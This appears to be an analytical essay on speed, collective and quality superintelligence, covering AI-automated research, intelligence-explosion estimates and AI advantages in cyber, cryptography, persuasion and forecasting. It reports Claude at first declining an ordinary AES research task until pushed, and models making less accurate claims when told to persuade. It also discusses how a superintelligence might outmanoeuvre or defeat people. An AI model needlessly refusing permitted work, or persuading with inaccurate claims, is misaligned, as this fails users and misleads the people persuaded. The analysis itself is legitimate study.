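Able mathematicians had looked for a proof for 167 years, which suggests that finding one took better reasoning. But quantity could also explain it, because many copies can do that much thinking quickly. If fifty mathematicians had worked on the problem full-time throughout, they would have spent about 8,000 working years on it. Around 6,000 copies could match that in a month if each thinks four times as fast as a person, and OpenAI used more copies than that on the Navier–Stokes problem. Lean could have picked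 out the successful attempt, as in that case.

Good judgement probably mattered as well as quantity, because a search through arguments this long needs a sense of where to look. But some of that judgement was Alpöge's, and Claude had also learned from the mathematics that earlier attempts produced. Giving an older Claude the same guidance and computation would show how much the better model mattered.

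### Uneven abilities

If models were simply becoming better at reasoning, they would probably improve at most kinds of intellectual work. METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 (2026) describes the model as weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from critical errors, at least in biology.

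One likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best where a verifier can mark the answers, as in mathematics and programming. Much of the progress may therefore be skill at particular kinds of work. That is still a gain in quality, which can be uneven, as in Bostrom's example of amusia (an inability to process music), but it is not yet evidence of a mind that generally reasons better than people. The weakness is only partial, because in TasteVal, models chose experiments more efficiently than experts when they had a clear score to aim for.

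### Separating the three forms

METR's time horizons, the ECI and ARC-AGI-3 mostly measure single agents, so running more copies explains little of the progress they show. These measures are much worse at separating quality from speed, because newer models usually write more and reason better. The comparisons at low effort and without written reasoning show that quality has improved substantially, but they cover too few models and tasks to estimate how much of overall progress is due to quality.

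BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts, comes closest to separating speed, collective and quality gains. A single Opus 5 agent answered 90.8% of the questions, compared with 84.3% for a single Opus 4.8 agent and 88.5% for the best Opus 4.8 team. Ten Opus 5 agents scored 93.6%, 3.1 points above the best single agent in the same series of tests, and finished 5.9 times as fast. On this test, the better model improved accuracy more than the extra copies did, while the copies accounted for most of the gain in speed. The proportions could be very different for work that is harder to divide or check.

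## Can an advantage in one form be turned into the others?

Bostrom holds that the three forms have equal indirect reach because each could in time build the other two. His argument needs four premises:

1. The other forms are possible.
2. A system with one kind of advantage is good enough at AI research to build them.
3. It can get whatever the work requires besides thought, such as chips, electricity and the results of experiments.
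4. It has enough time.

More copies and faster copies are possible, since developers already make both. It is still an open question whether any mind can reason far better than people can. If Deutsch is right that nothing can understand more than people can, then quality superintelligence is impossible and no collective could build one.

We can safely assume that a fast mind or a large collective would be skilled at AI research, since people already do it. We can be less certain that a quality superintelligence would be. The 2018 essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* objects that Bostrom sometimes treats intelligence as one quantity and sometimes as many separate skills. If the skills are separate, a mind could surpass people at most things and still be poor at building AI. Even a mind that was good at building AI might not know how to improve all its other skills. One commenter replied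 that such a mind could work on several skills at once.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, and broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. In its model, narrow abilities can accelerate while broad ones do not. A system that developed this way would use its lead to keep getting better at AI research without becoming much better at, say, diplomacy.

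### From numbers to quality

A developer can turn many attempts into a better model by keeping the successful ones and training the next model on them, a method called *expert iteration*. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 100 attempts on average. With 200 attempts per problem, it has an 87% chance of solving each one at least once, and a verifier picks out the correct solutions. If training on these raises the success rate to one in five, copies of the new model need an average of five attempts per problem instead of 100.

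The new model may also solve harder problems often enough to provide examples for another round. If each round raised the success rate on harder problems tenfold, a problem that took a billion attempts at the start would take a hundred after seven rounds. Expert iteration can therefore achieve far more than repeated attempts by an unchanged model, if practice on easier problems helps with harder ones.

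AlphaGo Zero learned Go in this way in 2017. Before each move, its neural network guided a search through 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, which produced better moves than the network did alone. DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search selected and the winner of each game, so the next search started from better predictions. The finished program had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. Even without search, it was nearly as strong as the version that beat the European champion in 2015, which was rated 3,144 and used search running on 176 graphics chips. AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, learned chess and the Japanese game shogi by the same method.

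Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that current reasoning models learn mathematics and programming in a similar way, through reinforcement learning on their own attempts. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that models that reason at length already produce better training data for their successors. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. This acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, though the timing alone does not show that they caused it.

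Expert iteration may have limits, since reinforcement learning gave small models few solutions that their base models could never find. The method also needs a quick and reliable way to check results. The rules of Go determine the winner immediately, whereas a biologist may wait months for a noisy result. Chan and colleagues say the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress, so much depends on how widely models can learn from verified attempts. Forethought, a research organisation, examined the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, and doubted that a shortage of data would stop progress from accelerating.

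### From quality to numbers and speed

A better researcher can find algorithms that need less computation, so the same chips can run more copies of an AI or run each copy faster. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, cut the training time of language models by 1%. AlphaEvolve also improved circuits in production chips. A developer can use a software improvement almost at once, but a better chip design usually takes years to reach a data center.

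Some of these gains have a low limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a program that uses a chip at 50% efficiency, which can at most double. If AI improves only one of two processes that a model depends on, the other soon accounts for most of the cost. They therefore expect spurts of progress where AI happens to be useful.

Quality can also turn into a large number of workers suddenly, when a model becomes good enough for a job. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that an AI agent uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task lasting up to eight hours. Copies of an expert-level model would therefore do the work of about 20 million researchers, if they needed no more computing power than today's models. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. The developer already has the chips, so it would gain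 this workforce without buying more.

Cunningham and colleagues also derive a rough exchange rate between quality and numbers from older studies of training and inference. They estimate that one more point on the ECI is worth 16% to 35% more copies. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so one copy of the newer model would be worth between 11 and 120 copies of the older one. The rate combines two studies that used different tasks and models, and it does not apply where the weaker model cannot do the job at all.

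That exception matters in research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates efficiency gains, which provide more AI research per chip, from capability gains, which reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. In its model, the tasks depend on one another, so extra copies of an AI help less and less while people still have to do some of the tasks, and only more capable AI can remove that obstacle.

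### From speed to quality

A fast mind can improve its reasoning by doing AI research faster. It can also use expert iteration, since one copy running a thousand times as fast makes as many attempts in the same time as a thousand ordinary copies.

Faster thinking does not by itself shorten the time it takes to train a model. Chan and colleagues say the largest training runs take three months or more. If researchers spend three months designing a model and three months training it, infinitely fast thought would only double the pace. A fast mind might avoid some of the delay by finding a more efficient way to train, or by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of starting again. Nobody knows how much time either method could save.

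### How much AI research AI already does

In its October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. AI's share was in the low single digits in January 2025, according to Chan and colleagues. Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from 1% in March. "Led" here means that Claude completed the work with only high-level human supervision.

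These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much faster research has become. If the 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. This estimate leaves out Claude's help with the other 74%, so the true speed-up may be greater.

The share of code written by AI is even harder to interpret. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of code of little value. A company whose engineers ask for ten throwaway tools a day will report a high share of AI-written code even if its research hardly speeds up. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that if engineers had spent half their time on other work, and new code were useless without that work, their output of useful code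 could at most double. Some of the eightfold increase may therefore be worth less than the code engineers wrote before, though others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides model building into engineering, such as writing code and supervising training, and research, which includes deciding what to try. The code figure mostly concerns engineering. For research decisions, Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

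Staff surveys are little help in measuring the overall effect. Anthropic's researchers estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how the questions were framed. METR also said that much of the internal evidence Anthropic redacted from the November assessment had several plausible interpretations.

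Even a reliable productivity figure would not show how much faster AI itself improves. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a roughly fortyfold productivity gain, about ten times the gain it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that staff working five times as fast would be enough, and estimates that the AI Futures Project's model implies about eight times as fast. The disagreement is mainly about how much research depends on things other than thought.

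### Can thought replace experiments?

A researcher with a new idea for training a model usually has to test it, which takes computing power. If research needs thought and experiments in nearly fixed proportions, extra thought soon stops helping, and no form of superintelligence can quickly use its advantage to gain the others without more chips.

Economists describe this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If σ is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, the scarcer input sets a ceiling. In the standard formula, with thought and computing power equally important at the start, even unlimited thought can multiply research effort by no more than

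2^(σ / (1 − σ))

This is 2 when σ is 0.5, about 5 when it is 0.7, and 512 when it is 0.9. A small error in σ can therefore change the forecast from computing power stopping an acceleration almost immediately to hardly limiting it for years.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. If the only inputs are staff and computing power, the estimate of σ is 2.58, which means thought could easily replace computing power. But the largest models also grew, and the cost of an experiment close to their size rose faster than wages. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw computing power, their estimate of σ was −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable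 from zero. If σ is zero, extra thought achieves nothing without extra experiments.

The 27 yearly observations are not enough to settle which is right. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, which makes the second estimate especially weak. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 and final training runs used 10%. The two figures may be based on different definitions of training, but the gap between them shows how little outsiders know about how companies divide their computing power.

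Epoch AI pointed to an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.7 between workers and machinery in American factories. If AI research were similar, an acceleration would stop early. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that only computing power for experiments drives better algorithms. This assumption rules out an acceleration from extra thought, so the paper is not evidence against one.

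Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* replies that computing power may not limit progress until a late stage. Better researchers can choose more informative experiments, run them on smaller models and use less computing power for each one. This argument is convincing if small experiments predict what will work in large models. But many past improvements, including the transformer, helped large models more than small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* accepts that this pattern can support either side, depending on one's other assumptions.

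We can also ask whether progress would speed up once AI did all the research. Let r be how strongly research effort improves software, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. If r is above 1, each improvement adds enough AI research to make the next one come sooner. Chan and colleagues take central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three fields of AI research from work by Ho and Whitfill. They calculate that progress would then become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

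Two of the three estimates have ranges that extend below 1, and all of them leave out limits on computing power. The calculation also uses an average λ of 1.4, so doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6. This is the opposite of a parallelisation penalty, and it probably reflects growth in computing power over the same period. If λ were 0.5 and r stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take over three and a half years.

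In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) also adjust for computing power. If computing power accounts for two thirds of research effort, the returns to extra thought fall to about a third and r drops below 1. Doubling progress would then take eight times as much thought, which matches the AI Futures Project's figure. Ho and Whitfill propose to settle the matter by giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring what each team achieves.

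Cunningham and colleagues propose a way for companies to test this question. They roughly estimate that progress would keep accelerating on its own if each extra ECI point raised research effort by at least 15%. A fourfold productivity gain over 16 points is only 9% per point, and the fourfold figure is probably too high. They add that the return has been rising. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

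A shortage of computing power would slow the conversions, but it wouldn't refute Bostrom's claim of equal indirect reach, because he allows a system time to build or buy whatever it needs. Better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips, and AI might eventually help make the chips too. His claim is therefore plausible if greater quality is possible and the system has access to the physical economy. But the claim doesn't cover how long the conversion takes. A collective with good verifiers and plenty of chips could begin improving its reasoning today, while a fast mind without a laboratory might wait years for the same result.

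### Which lead can a rival match?

A rival can match a lead in numbers without any new ideas by buying more chips, as long as it has the money, the electricity and a willing seller. If a rival could run a tenth as many agents as the leader, and its capacity grew 4.6-fold a year, as the world's did in the latest estimate, it would take about 18 months to reach the leader's present level. A rival can also buy chips to match a lead in speed if that lead comes from chips on the open market. A speed lead that comes from the leader's own hardware or software is harder to match.

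Better reasoning is difficult to discover but easier to copy. A rival can skip much of the research behind a stronger model by training its own model on the stronger one's outputs, which is called distillation. In 2025, DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller models using about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1. One with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 47.0% when the same base model was trained directly with reinforcement learning.

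Edwards and Emberson, cited by Chan and colleagues, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by four months. If the time horizons METR measures double every 3.6 months, a four-month lead means the leader's agents can complete tasks about 2.2 times as long as the open models can. Distillation is only one possible reason for the small gap, since developers of open models also do their own research and learn from published work.

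The gap may be wider on unfamiliar problems than it is in test scores. Companies can also make copying harder by hiding a model's written reasoning or keeping their best model to themselves. OpenAI used an unreleased model for the Navier–Stokes proof, so rivals could not train on its outputs. Methods can also leak, and Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to protect information that could "accelerate other AI developers".

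How much a four-month lag matters also depends on the pace of progress. If AI research became ten times as fast for the leader, as in the calculation by Chan and colleagues, a rival four months behind would be more than three years behind at today's rate of progress.

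## Which forms of advantage matter in strategic contests?

A four-month lead in AI could decide some contests and barely affect others, depending partly on what limits the contestants. The limit may be the number of places to search, the lack of an idea, or the time an opponent takes to reply. The lead's value also depends on the rival, because an advantage that both sides have may cancel out.

### Cybersecurity

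Attackers search software for flaws that would let them in, and defenders try to find and fix the same flaws first. This search is easy to divide, since each copy of a model can examine a different part of a program. A copy can often check its own result by running the program to see whether the flaw is real. Repeated attempts work best under these conditions, so having many copies is a large advantage.

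In 2026, AI systems began to find software flaws faster than people could deal with them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited flaws in almost every piece of software the company tried it on. Genewein and colleagues cite an OpenAI project in which AI found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, and drafted fixes for them. According to Anthropic, the people who sort, confirm and repair such flaws are struggling to keep up. Most of the flaws already existed, so the surge in discoveries doesn't mean that software has become less secure.

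In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than a hundred other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). They also wrote that AI is already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Genewein and colleagues expect cheaper AI to lead both attackers and defenders to use far more of it.

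An attacker may need only one flaw that the defenders missed, so two sides with equal numbers may not be evenly matched. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers have a 50% chance of finding each one that is still there. If the defenders have a 90% chance of fixing each flaw first, the attackers have a 99% chance of finding a way in. That falls to 39% if the defenders' chance is 99%, and to 5% if it is 99.9%. Defenders therefore gain most from a search that is almost complete. They can start before the software is released and read all of its code, which attackers often can't.

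Installing the fixes is the slow part. A hospital may have to test an update before using it, and more copies of an AI don't shorten that wait unless they can do the testing. Copies of one model also share blind spots, so a better model may find flaws that any number of older copies would miss.

### Cryptography

People who design codes try to make them too much work for anyone to break. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. A billion machines that each tested a trillion keys a second would need about 11 billion years to try them all, so adding more machines achieves very little by itself.

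A new idea can save far more work than extra machines could do. NIST, the US standards institute, was considering future use of HAWK, a method for signing digital documents. HAWK had survived two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview found a symmetry in its mathematics that nobody had exploited. Using that symmetry cut the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, and HAWK was not yet in use.

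Using several agents helped produce the idea. They worked on HAWK for about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. One agent dismissed the key idea as unworkable, another found a way to use it, and they exchanged messages until they agreed. The Anthropic researcher who supervised them was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

The same model also sped up the best attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, by a factor of 200 to 800. This took a billion output tokens, which one copy writing 50 tokens a second would need 231 days to produce. Claude at first declined to try, saying AES was too well studied, and a researcher had to keep telling it to look for something new. Anthropic says that a year earlier, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers. That suggests better reasoning mattered, though Anthropic does not report giving an older model the same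 number of tokens.

*Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) argues that code-breaking suits AI agents especially well because a computer can run an attack and show at once whether it works. The HAWK attack could be tested this way, but nobody can run the AES attack because it needs about 4 × 10^31 chosen messages. Two researchers instead spent nearly a month checking the argument for it.

Work on RSA, an older encryption system, shows the difference between a gain in efficiency and a new idea. RSA relies on the difficulty of recovering two large prime numbers from their product. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found two ways to make attacks on outdated 1024-bit keys cheaper. Longer modern keys remain secure.

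*Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) reports that two agents repeated an earlier laboratory forgery of a signature with 391 years of single-core computing time instead of 1,380. Most of this modest 3.5-fold saving came from better code and organisation. The calendar time fell much further, from five months to under four days, because the agents could use up to 300,000 cores. DeepMind also estimates a 1,600-fold gain for a harder kind of forgery and a 30-fold saving on each additional key when breaking many keys. These would be larger advances in method, but nobody has yet tested them at full scale.

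Two records set in September 2026 for factoring RSA numbers also came mainly from better engineering. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) reports that both teams used the established method unchanged and that AI made the work roughly four to eight times faster. The 2048-bit keys in common use are still about 10^11 times beyond the reach of ordinary computers. Without a better method, an attacker whose computing power grew 2.6-fold a year, as the world's recently did, would need more than 26 years to close that gap.

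On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to those standards in several years' time, and now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

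The companies are keeping their methods secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of the success came from better ideas and how much from the scale of the search. Such a lead may not last long, because two companies made discoveries of this kind separately within a few months, and others may well follow. A defender who hears that a code is weak can also replace it without being able to find the weakness. A secret advantage in cryptography is therefore powerful while it stays secret, and remains so afterwards against any old messages the attacker has recorded.

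### Financial markets

When a share price changes on one exchange, out-of-date offers briefly remain on others. Trading firms race to accept those offers before their owners can cancel them. The firm whose message arrives first gets the trade, even if a slower rival is cleverer.

Ordinary market data show only the winners of these races. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2021), Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill used exchange records that also include failed attempts. They found about one race a minute for each stock in the FTSE 100, the index of large companies listed in London. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and they made up about 20% of trading volume.

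These races reward fast reactions rather than fast thought. A language model writing 50 tokens a second takes 20,000 millionths of a second to produce one token, which is enough time for thousands of such races. Firms win by using simple programs written in advance and placing their computers in the exchange's own data center. A smarter system could help design the equipment, but it would have no time to think during the race.

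The gains are also limited. An average race is worth about half a tick, where a tick is the smallest amount by which a price can move. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the total at stake in the world's stock markets is around $5 billion a year. Six firms accounted for over 80% of wins and losses. A firm that already arrives first gains nothing by arriving sooner, and it loses its lead when its rivals buy the same equipment.

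How much speed matters in trading depends on the exchange's rules. If an exchange collected orders for a tenth of a second and then traded them all at one price, being a few millionths of a second ahead would rarely matter. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that a design that eliminated races to trade first would cut the market's cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to trade without delay, by 17%. An investor who holds shares for months depends far more on judging companies well than on trading quickly.

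### Persuasion

Rival campaigns often compete to persuade the same voters, customers or donors. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested what makes an AI persuasive in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments, 76,977 people in Britain each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues and rated their agreement before and after.

Larger models were more persuasive, but not by much. Ten times the training compute moved people's views by an extra 1.6 points on a 100-point scale, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The study also tested best-of-N with an imperfect verifier: a second model trained to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade best. Choosing replies this way raised a small model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, level with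 the older version of GPT-4o, a much stronger model.

Models persuaded people most by making factual claims, though not all of these were accurate. Telling a model to argue with information made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade, and each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. But the most persuasive settings were often less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise.

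In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can beat the best human persuaders. They set several models against champion debaters, who chose the issues, prepared for them and could win prizes of up to £1,000. Some debaters returned for a second round after about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them. The researchers also tested an AI that had to write as slowly and briefly as a person.

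| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Points behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Champion debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Champion debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

When restricted to human speed and length, the AI did no better than the coached debaters, so its advantage came from how much it could write in the time. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the restriction and about 12 with it. This comparison separates speed from quality more clearly than most contests between AI and people. The result applies to text conversations between strangers, and someone who already knows the listener might do better.

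The number of persuaders matters because persuasion also depends on how many people they can reach. The median conversation in the study lasted 14 minutes. To hold one with each of 10 million voters in the ten weeks before an election, a campaign would need about 5,800 full-time canvassers, or enough chips to run the AI. However, the study's participants were paid, and most voters might not agree to such a conversation.

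The effects also faded. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A campaign would therefore gain most by reaching people shortly before they decide. Its opponents could also use AI, in which case the side with the more persuasive AI would gain only the difference between the two effects.

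### Forecasting and negotiation

A government or investor who predicts events better than its rivals can prepare for them first. The usual standard for AI is the *superforecaster*, a person with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported error scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best AI model on its ForecastBench test, where lower is better. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and at that rate they would match superforecasters around the end of 2026. These figures predate the current generation of models.

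Extra copies can cover more questions, and speed helps a forecaster revise predictions as soon as news arrives. Neither helps much with a single hard question, because copies make similar errors and thinking for longer does not reveal facts that nobody has gathered. The main advantage is therefore better judgement about the evidence. Even a small edge in judgement can add up if a forecaster can use it often. Someone with a 52% chance of winning each even-money bet has about an 89% chance of being ahead after a thousand bets.

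In negotiation, skill can win no more than the other side is willing to give up. If a buyer would pay up to £800 for a bicycle and the seller would accept £600, they are bargaining over £200, and no amount of intelligence will get the buyer a price of £500 from a seller who knows their own limit. Within that range, the better model seems to get the better deal. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues had AI agents bargain for buyers and sellers, and found that agents built on different models got significantly different deals. Some agents also overspent or accepted unreasonable prices. People could therefore lose money because their agent is weaker than the other side's.

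Collective superintelligence can also get a better deal by finding a better seller. Suppose sellers' lowest acceptable prices are spread evenly between £600 and £800. A single seller's limit averages £700, but the lowest limit among ten sellers averages about £618. An agent that contacts ten sellers at once may therefore do better than a brilliant negotiator who talks to one. This doesn't work where there is only one possible partner, as in a peace treaty.

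### Military and political decisions

Armies try to notice, decide and act before their opponents can respond. By Amdahl's law, faster thought shortens only the part of this process spent thinking. Suppose a ship detects a low-flying missile 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, the missile will arrive in 83 seconds. If an officer takes 40 seconds to identify it and approve a response, a system that did both instantly would almost double the time left to act.

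Larger operations, by contrast, may gain little from faster planning. If an army needs a day to gather information, two hours to plan, an hour to get approval and three days to move its troops, instant planning would save two hours out of 99. Better planning could save much more, for example by finding a way to reach the same goal with fewer troops.

Getting authorization to act also takes time, often for good reason. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five approaching American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. A system authorized to retaliate immediately would have left him no time to correct the mistake.

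In diplomacy and politics, much of the pace depends on how quickly opponents reply. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy and his advisers, many of whom at first favoured an air strike, deliberated for six days before he announced a naval blockade. A group that thought a hundred times faster could have had the same discussion in under an hour and a half. But it would still have had to wait for aerial photographs, and for a letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that took about twelve hours to reach Washington. A fast mind or a large team could use such waits to prepare for every likely reply. If the main uncertainty is what the opponent wants, though, understanding him better would help more than speed or a larger team.

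These cases draw on history and arithmetic rather than experiments. They show where faster decisions could help, but not how much an AI would gain in a real conflict.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposes a general way to think about such differences. He suggests asking how much a task would benefit from more intelligence and what else it needs, much as economists ask how much one more worker or machine would add to a factory's output. He lists five limits: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the complexity of some systems, constraints from people and their institutions, and the laws of physics. He expects that greater intelligence will eventually make it possible to get around many of these limits, but not the laws of physics.

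The evidence supports the idea that returns to intelligence vary widely between tasks. In political persuasion, ten times the training compute adds only 1.6 points, which is close to a direct measurement of the marginal return. In the trading races, more intelligence during the race gives no advantage. Cryptography is harder to classify because its returns are uneven. Years of extra effort may achieve nothing until one idea saves a factor of 67 million, so low returns so far are a poor guide to the next improvement.

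The idea is also more useful when one considers speed, numbers and quality separately. Making an AI debater faster added about four points, but there is no sign that it argued better than a coached champion when both used the same number of words.

Amodei's main examples are shared goals such as curing diseases, where one researcher's success doesn't depend on another's failure. In a contest, even a very large gain may give no advantage if the rival makes it too, and a tiny gain can decide the outcome if the sides are otherwise equal, as in an election won by half a point.

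### Are people already near the ceiling?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think superhuman AI would gain much less than many people fear. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) summarises their view as treating AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish intelligence from power and argue that people's power over their environment comes more from tools and knowledge than from biology. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

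One argument against a superintelligence having a large advantage in forecasting is that some errors are unavoidable. If an event really has a 70% chance of happening, the best possible forecast is 70%, and it will still look wrong three times in ten. If the best human forecasters are already close to this limit, a superintelligence could hardly do better.

Forecasting has such a limit, but it depends on what information exists. An election may be unpredictable from published polls but much more predictable to someone who has also read every local newspaper. People may be near the limit only for the information they have time to use. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, argues that events have already refuted some of the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion, or soon will. The 2025 ForecastBench scores do not settle this, since a system that matches superforecasters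 could stop there or keep improving.

The persuasion results are mixed evidence. The AI clearly beat trained people, including professional canvassers in a test with real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity, and the AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers. But giving a few pence to a good cause is hardly acting against one's interests, so this doesn't directly refute the prediction. In the test at human speed, the AI showed no improvement over the coached debaters in persuasiveness per word, which supports part of the argument. That doesn't mean people are near the ceiling for the whole task, because writing 294 words in a second, which a person can't do, was enough for the AI to win.

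### Options that nobody foresees

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make nearly the opposite argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A chess beginner can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without being able to say how. Likewise, they argue, people shouldn't conclude that a superintelligence couldn't defeat them just because they can't describe how it would. The Aztecs could not have prepared for guns, because they did not know such weapons were possible.

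This argument is about quality, since speed and numbers mostly help to carry out plans that rivals can also imagine. It requires that there be something left to discover. A careful child can draw against any opponent at noughts and crosses, because people have worked out the whole game. The argument is stronger in fields that people understand less well, such as biology or the human mind.

The claim that better reasoning finds unexpected options is correct in at least one field where many able people had looked, cryptography. Experts had studied HAWK for two years without noticing the symmetry that the AI exploited, and the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found had gone unreported for as long as the codes had been in use. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, cites these cases to illustrate that AI will work things out in ways people did not anticipate.

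The side with the better reasoner does not necessarily win. Cryptographers had not foreseen these particular weaknesses, but they expected someone to find some eventually. They had prepared replacement standards for a different threat, quantum computers, and those standards are now the defence. People also understood the HAWK attack once they saw it, so it did not depend on reasoning that humans can't follow.

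An unexpected plan also takes time and access to carry out, and a defender can restrict both without knowing the plan. DeepMind's forged signature required about four billion requests to the signing device. Limiting the device to ten requests a second would have delayed the attack by more than twelve years, even if its owner had never heard of the method.
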